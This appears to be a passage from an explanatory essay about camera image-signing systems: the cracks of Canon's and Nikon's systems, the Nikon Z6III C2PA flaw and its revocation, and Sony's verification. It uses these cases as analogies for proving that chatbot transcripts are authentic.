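### The keys inside Canon and Nikon cameras

A photo contest can spend four weeks checking a few hundred entries, but a news agency has to judge a picture within minutes. Canon and Nikon each offered a system that they said could verify a picture instantly.

Canon's system was called Original Data Security. The camera used a secret key to calculate a code from each picture, much as a website calculates the tags in a TLS session, and a separate kit checked the code. A version for the EOS-1D Mark III received a security certificate in 2007 at the second-lowest of seven levels, according to sec-certs. Photography Bay (2010) quotes a statement by the software company ElcomSoft that news agencies including the Associated Press used the system.

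On November 30, 2010, ElcomSoft announced in *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) that it had extracted the key from a Canon camera and could use it to make Canon's verification kit accept any picture as an original. Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) describes some of the resulting fakes, including a moon landing with a Soviet flag and a Statue of Liberty holding a sickle.

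The camera stored the key in disguised form but kept a readable copy in its working memory, where ElcomSoft's researchers found it. They also worked out how to recover the key from its disguised form. Canon released a new version of the system, which the researchers also broke. ElcomSoft called the problem a design flaw that Canon couldn't fix in existing cameras.

Nikon used stronger cryptography. Schneier explains in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* that the camera hashed the picture and its metadata separately, then signed both hashes with a secret key. Nikon's software needed only the public key to check the signatures, so a forger could learn nothing useful from the software. But the secret key was in the camera, and Nikon had protected it badly. ElcomSoft (2011) announced on April 28 that it had extracted this key as well.

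ElcomSoft had told several Nikon branches about the flaw and got "no meaningful response", according to the statement in Photography Bay (2011). The company gained publicity from these announcements, so its account of how the manufacturers behaved may be one-sided. Its claim about the flaw is more credible, because ElcomSoft posted its forged Nikon pictures online and anyone with Nikon's software could test them.

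Both companies had put a secret in a device that a forger could buy and take apart. Signed chats would not have this weakness, because the provider's key would stay on its own servers, and a user would have to break into them to forge a signature.

### How a camera signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon tried again on August 27, 2025, with an update for its Z6III camera that added content credentials under the C2PA standard. Nikon said the service was mainly for media organizations and for creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Eight days later, the company confirmed a problem that photographer Adam Horshack had discovered.

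Horshack didn't need the key. The Z6III can combine two exposures into one picture, and it lets the user choose an existing raw file from the memory card as the first exposure. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack used this:

- With a second Z6III that couldn't sign pictures, Horshack photographed a screen showing the words "Hacked by Horshack!"
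- Horshack moved the memory card to the signing camera and selected that picture as the first exposure.
- For the second exposure, Horshack left the lens cap on, which produced a black frame.
- The signing camera combined the two in a mode that keeps the lighter one at every point, and signed the result.

If a point in the first picture has a brightness of 180, for example, the same point in the black frame has a brightness of about 0, so the camera keeps the 180. The signed picture is therefore a copy of the first one. Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary* points out that the camera failed to check whether the first exposure was authentic.

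Horshack then wrote a program that converts any picture into Nikon's raw format. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*, Horshack presents an image that Google's Gemini made and the Z6III signed, showing a pug flying a passenger jet. The colors were wrong because the conversion was unfinished, but an online checking tool accepted the image.

This is almost the same flaw as signing invented turns in a chat, and it has the same remedy. Before a camera includes an old picture in a new signed one, it should check that the old picture has a valid signature. If it doesn't, the camera should record that the old picture came from somewhere else.

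### What happened to the honest pictures

Nikon suspended the service, but at first this only stopped it from issuing new certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing photos as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud service.

About two weeks later, Nikon e-mailed its customers that it was withdrawing every certificate it had issued, and that the credentials on existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance" (PetaPixel, *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, 2025). Even photographers who had used the camera honestly now had no better proof for their pictures than if they had never been signed.

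Nikon didn't have a good alternative. The flaw had existed since the service began, and the forged pictures had the same kind of signature as the real ones, so neither the date nor the kind of signature could show whether a picture was genuine. Reuters had been in a similar position with Hajj's 920 pictures, although its editors could have examined them one by one.

For a while after the withdrawal, honest photographers lacked Nikon's backing, and forged pictures could still pass. Common checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid, but didn't do so by default. When Horshack made one tool do the lookup, it rejected the forged pictures. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the lookup the default. Meanwhile, other checking sites went on accepting the forgeries, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

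A chatbot provider that had to withdraw its signatures could still help honest users if it had kept a hash of every answer it produced. It could check disputed answers against those hashes and re-sign the genuine ones. Nikon couldn't do this because the pictures had never passed through its servers. A provider that deletes everything after 30 days, including hashes, couldn't do it for older chats either.

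Nikon's service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) gives the list of changes for the camera's October update, which includes fixes for burst photography and old lenses but doesn't mention signing.

### Signed pictures in 2026

Other manufacturers have made more progress. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony began field trials with news organizations in 2023 and that some now use its system for everyday reporting and at international sporting events. Canon introduced a new system for news organizations in May 2026, and several Leica cameras can sign pictures. Fujifilm and Panasonic support the C2PA standard but had not released anything by December. Agence France-Presse had tested signed pictures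 with a prototype Nikon before the flaw came to light, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service*.

On December 2, 2026, Sony opened its system to individual photographers with any of ten camera models. A license to sign still pictures costs $24.99 a year. Photographers can upload a signed picture to Camera Verify, which produces a web page confirming that a Sony camera took the picture and summarizing any edits. One page a month is free, and 30 a month cost $7.99.

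A photographer can post the picture with a link to Sony's page, so the proof is still available if a social media site strips the picture's content credentials. As with a shared chat, the link helps only readers who follow it.

According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, photographers can prove how they edited a picture without revealing the original. They choose which details to show, though Sony requires some. An AI provider could handle private material in a chat in a similar way. For example, it could let a politician hide a message about an illness but require a notice that one message is missing.

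### Photographing a screen

A false picture can carry a valid signature. Without stealing a key or exploiting a software flaw, someone can display an AI-generated image on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature is valid because the camera did take the photograph.

Sony tries to detect photographs of screens by recording depth information at the moment of exposure, because a screen is flat and a real street has objects at different distances. Stout notes that the check is sometimes inconclusive, and it can't detect a scene staged with actors. Sony states that it verifies how a photographer made a picture, not whether the claims about the picture are true.

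Dictating a sentence to a chatbot is like photographing a screen. The provider's signature on the sentence would be just as correct as the camera's signature on the photograph. To catch the worker who dictated the sentence, a checker needs to know what text the model received, just as catching the photographer requires knowing what was in front of the lens. A signature over the complete input, including custom instructions, would therefore serve the same purpose as Sony's depth check. It would probably work better, because the provider has the exact text and doesn't have to infer anything from measurements.

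Someone could also use a signing camera to make an altered chat look genuine. If the worker changed an answer in the browser and photographed the laptop with one of Sony's cameras, the signature would be valid. Sony's system might report that the subject was flat, but a screen showing an unaltered chat is flat too. The signature is no evidence of what the chatbot wrote, since it covers the light from the screen and not the provider's text.

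### How closely the two match

A raw file, like the provider's full log of a chat, preserves what existed before anyone selected or edited it. The log is harder to forge because the provider holds it, whereas the photographer holds the raw file. Horshack's program, which can make a Nikon raw file out of any picture, is worrying for contests, and Horshack planned to release it for free. World Press Photo asks for seven frames when a photographer has only JPEGs, but for just one raw file per picture otherwise. Asking for the neighboring raw files too would make forgery more work, because the forger would have to invent a whole consistent series.

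Leaving out turns can be like cropping a photo, but only when they come from the beginning or end of the chat. Removing turns from the middle is worse because it can join the question about a typical family to the answer about a trucking company. The photographic equivalent is cutting a strip from the middle of a picture and pushing the two sides together, which the contest forbids. Even an ordinary crop can mislead if it removes something important, such as an opening message that tells the chatbot what to write.

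A leading prompt resembles a posed portrait if readers can see it, and a staged scene if they can't. World Press Photo's *2026 Contest Judging Procedures* defines staging as arranging something to mislead the audience. Portrait photographers may tell people how to pose, provided the caption discloses it. By that standard, Sanders's questions in the video were like disclosed directions, because viewers could hear them and judge their influence. Masnick's priming of Claude was acceptable for the same reason. A custom instruction that readers never learn about is closer to staging.

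Choosing one of the fifty regenerated answers is like a photographer choosing one frame from a burst. Newsrooms accept this practice because even an unusual frame normally shows something that happened. The choice can still be unfair, for example if a politician caught mid-blink looks drunk. The frames before and after would show the blink, just as the other forty-nine answers would show that "Yes" was rare.

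The biggest difference is who can demand the original. World Press Photo can ask for it because photographers want the prize. In 2016, 99 percent of them sent their files, and the foundation excluded the two entries whose files didn't arrive. It also bans people for five years after a second exclusion for altering pictures. World Press Photo's *WPPF Technical Report* (2019) records two such bans that year. Reuters had similar power over Hajj because he depended on the agency for work.

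Nobody has that kind of power over a politician who posts a chat. Courts can demand a log in a lawsuit, and records laws cover some officials, but a candidate can normally ignore a request from a journalist or an opponent without penalty.

Newsrooms control what they publish. According to CJR, the Associated Press doesn't use a picture if there is any question about its integrity, and the caption must explain any alteration made by a source, such as obscured faces. A newspaper could apply the same rules to chats by refusing to reproduce a politician's screenshot without a link or a signature, and by marking every gap in a transcript it prints. The politician could still post the screenshot directly to followers, who would probably see it before any newspaper decided what to do.
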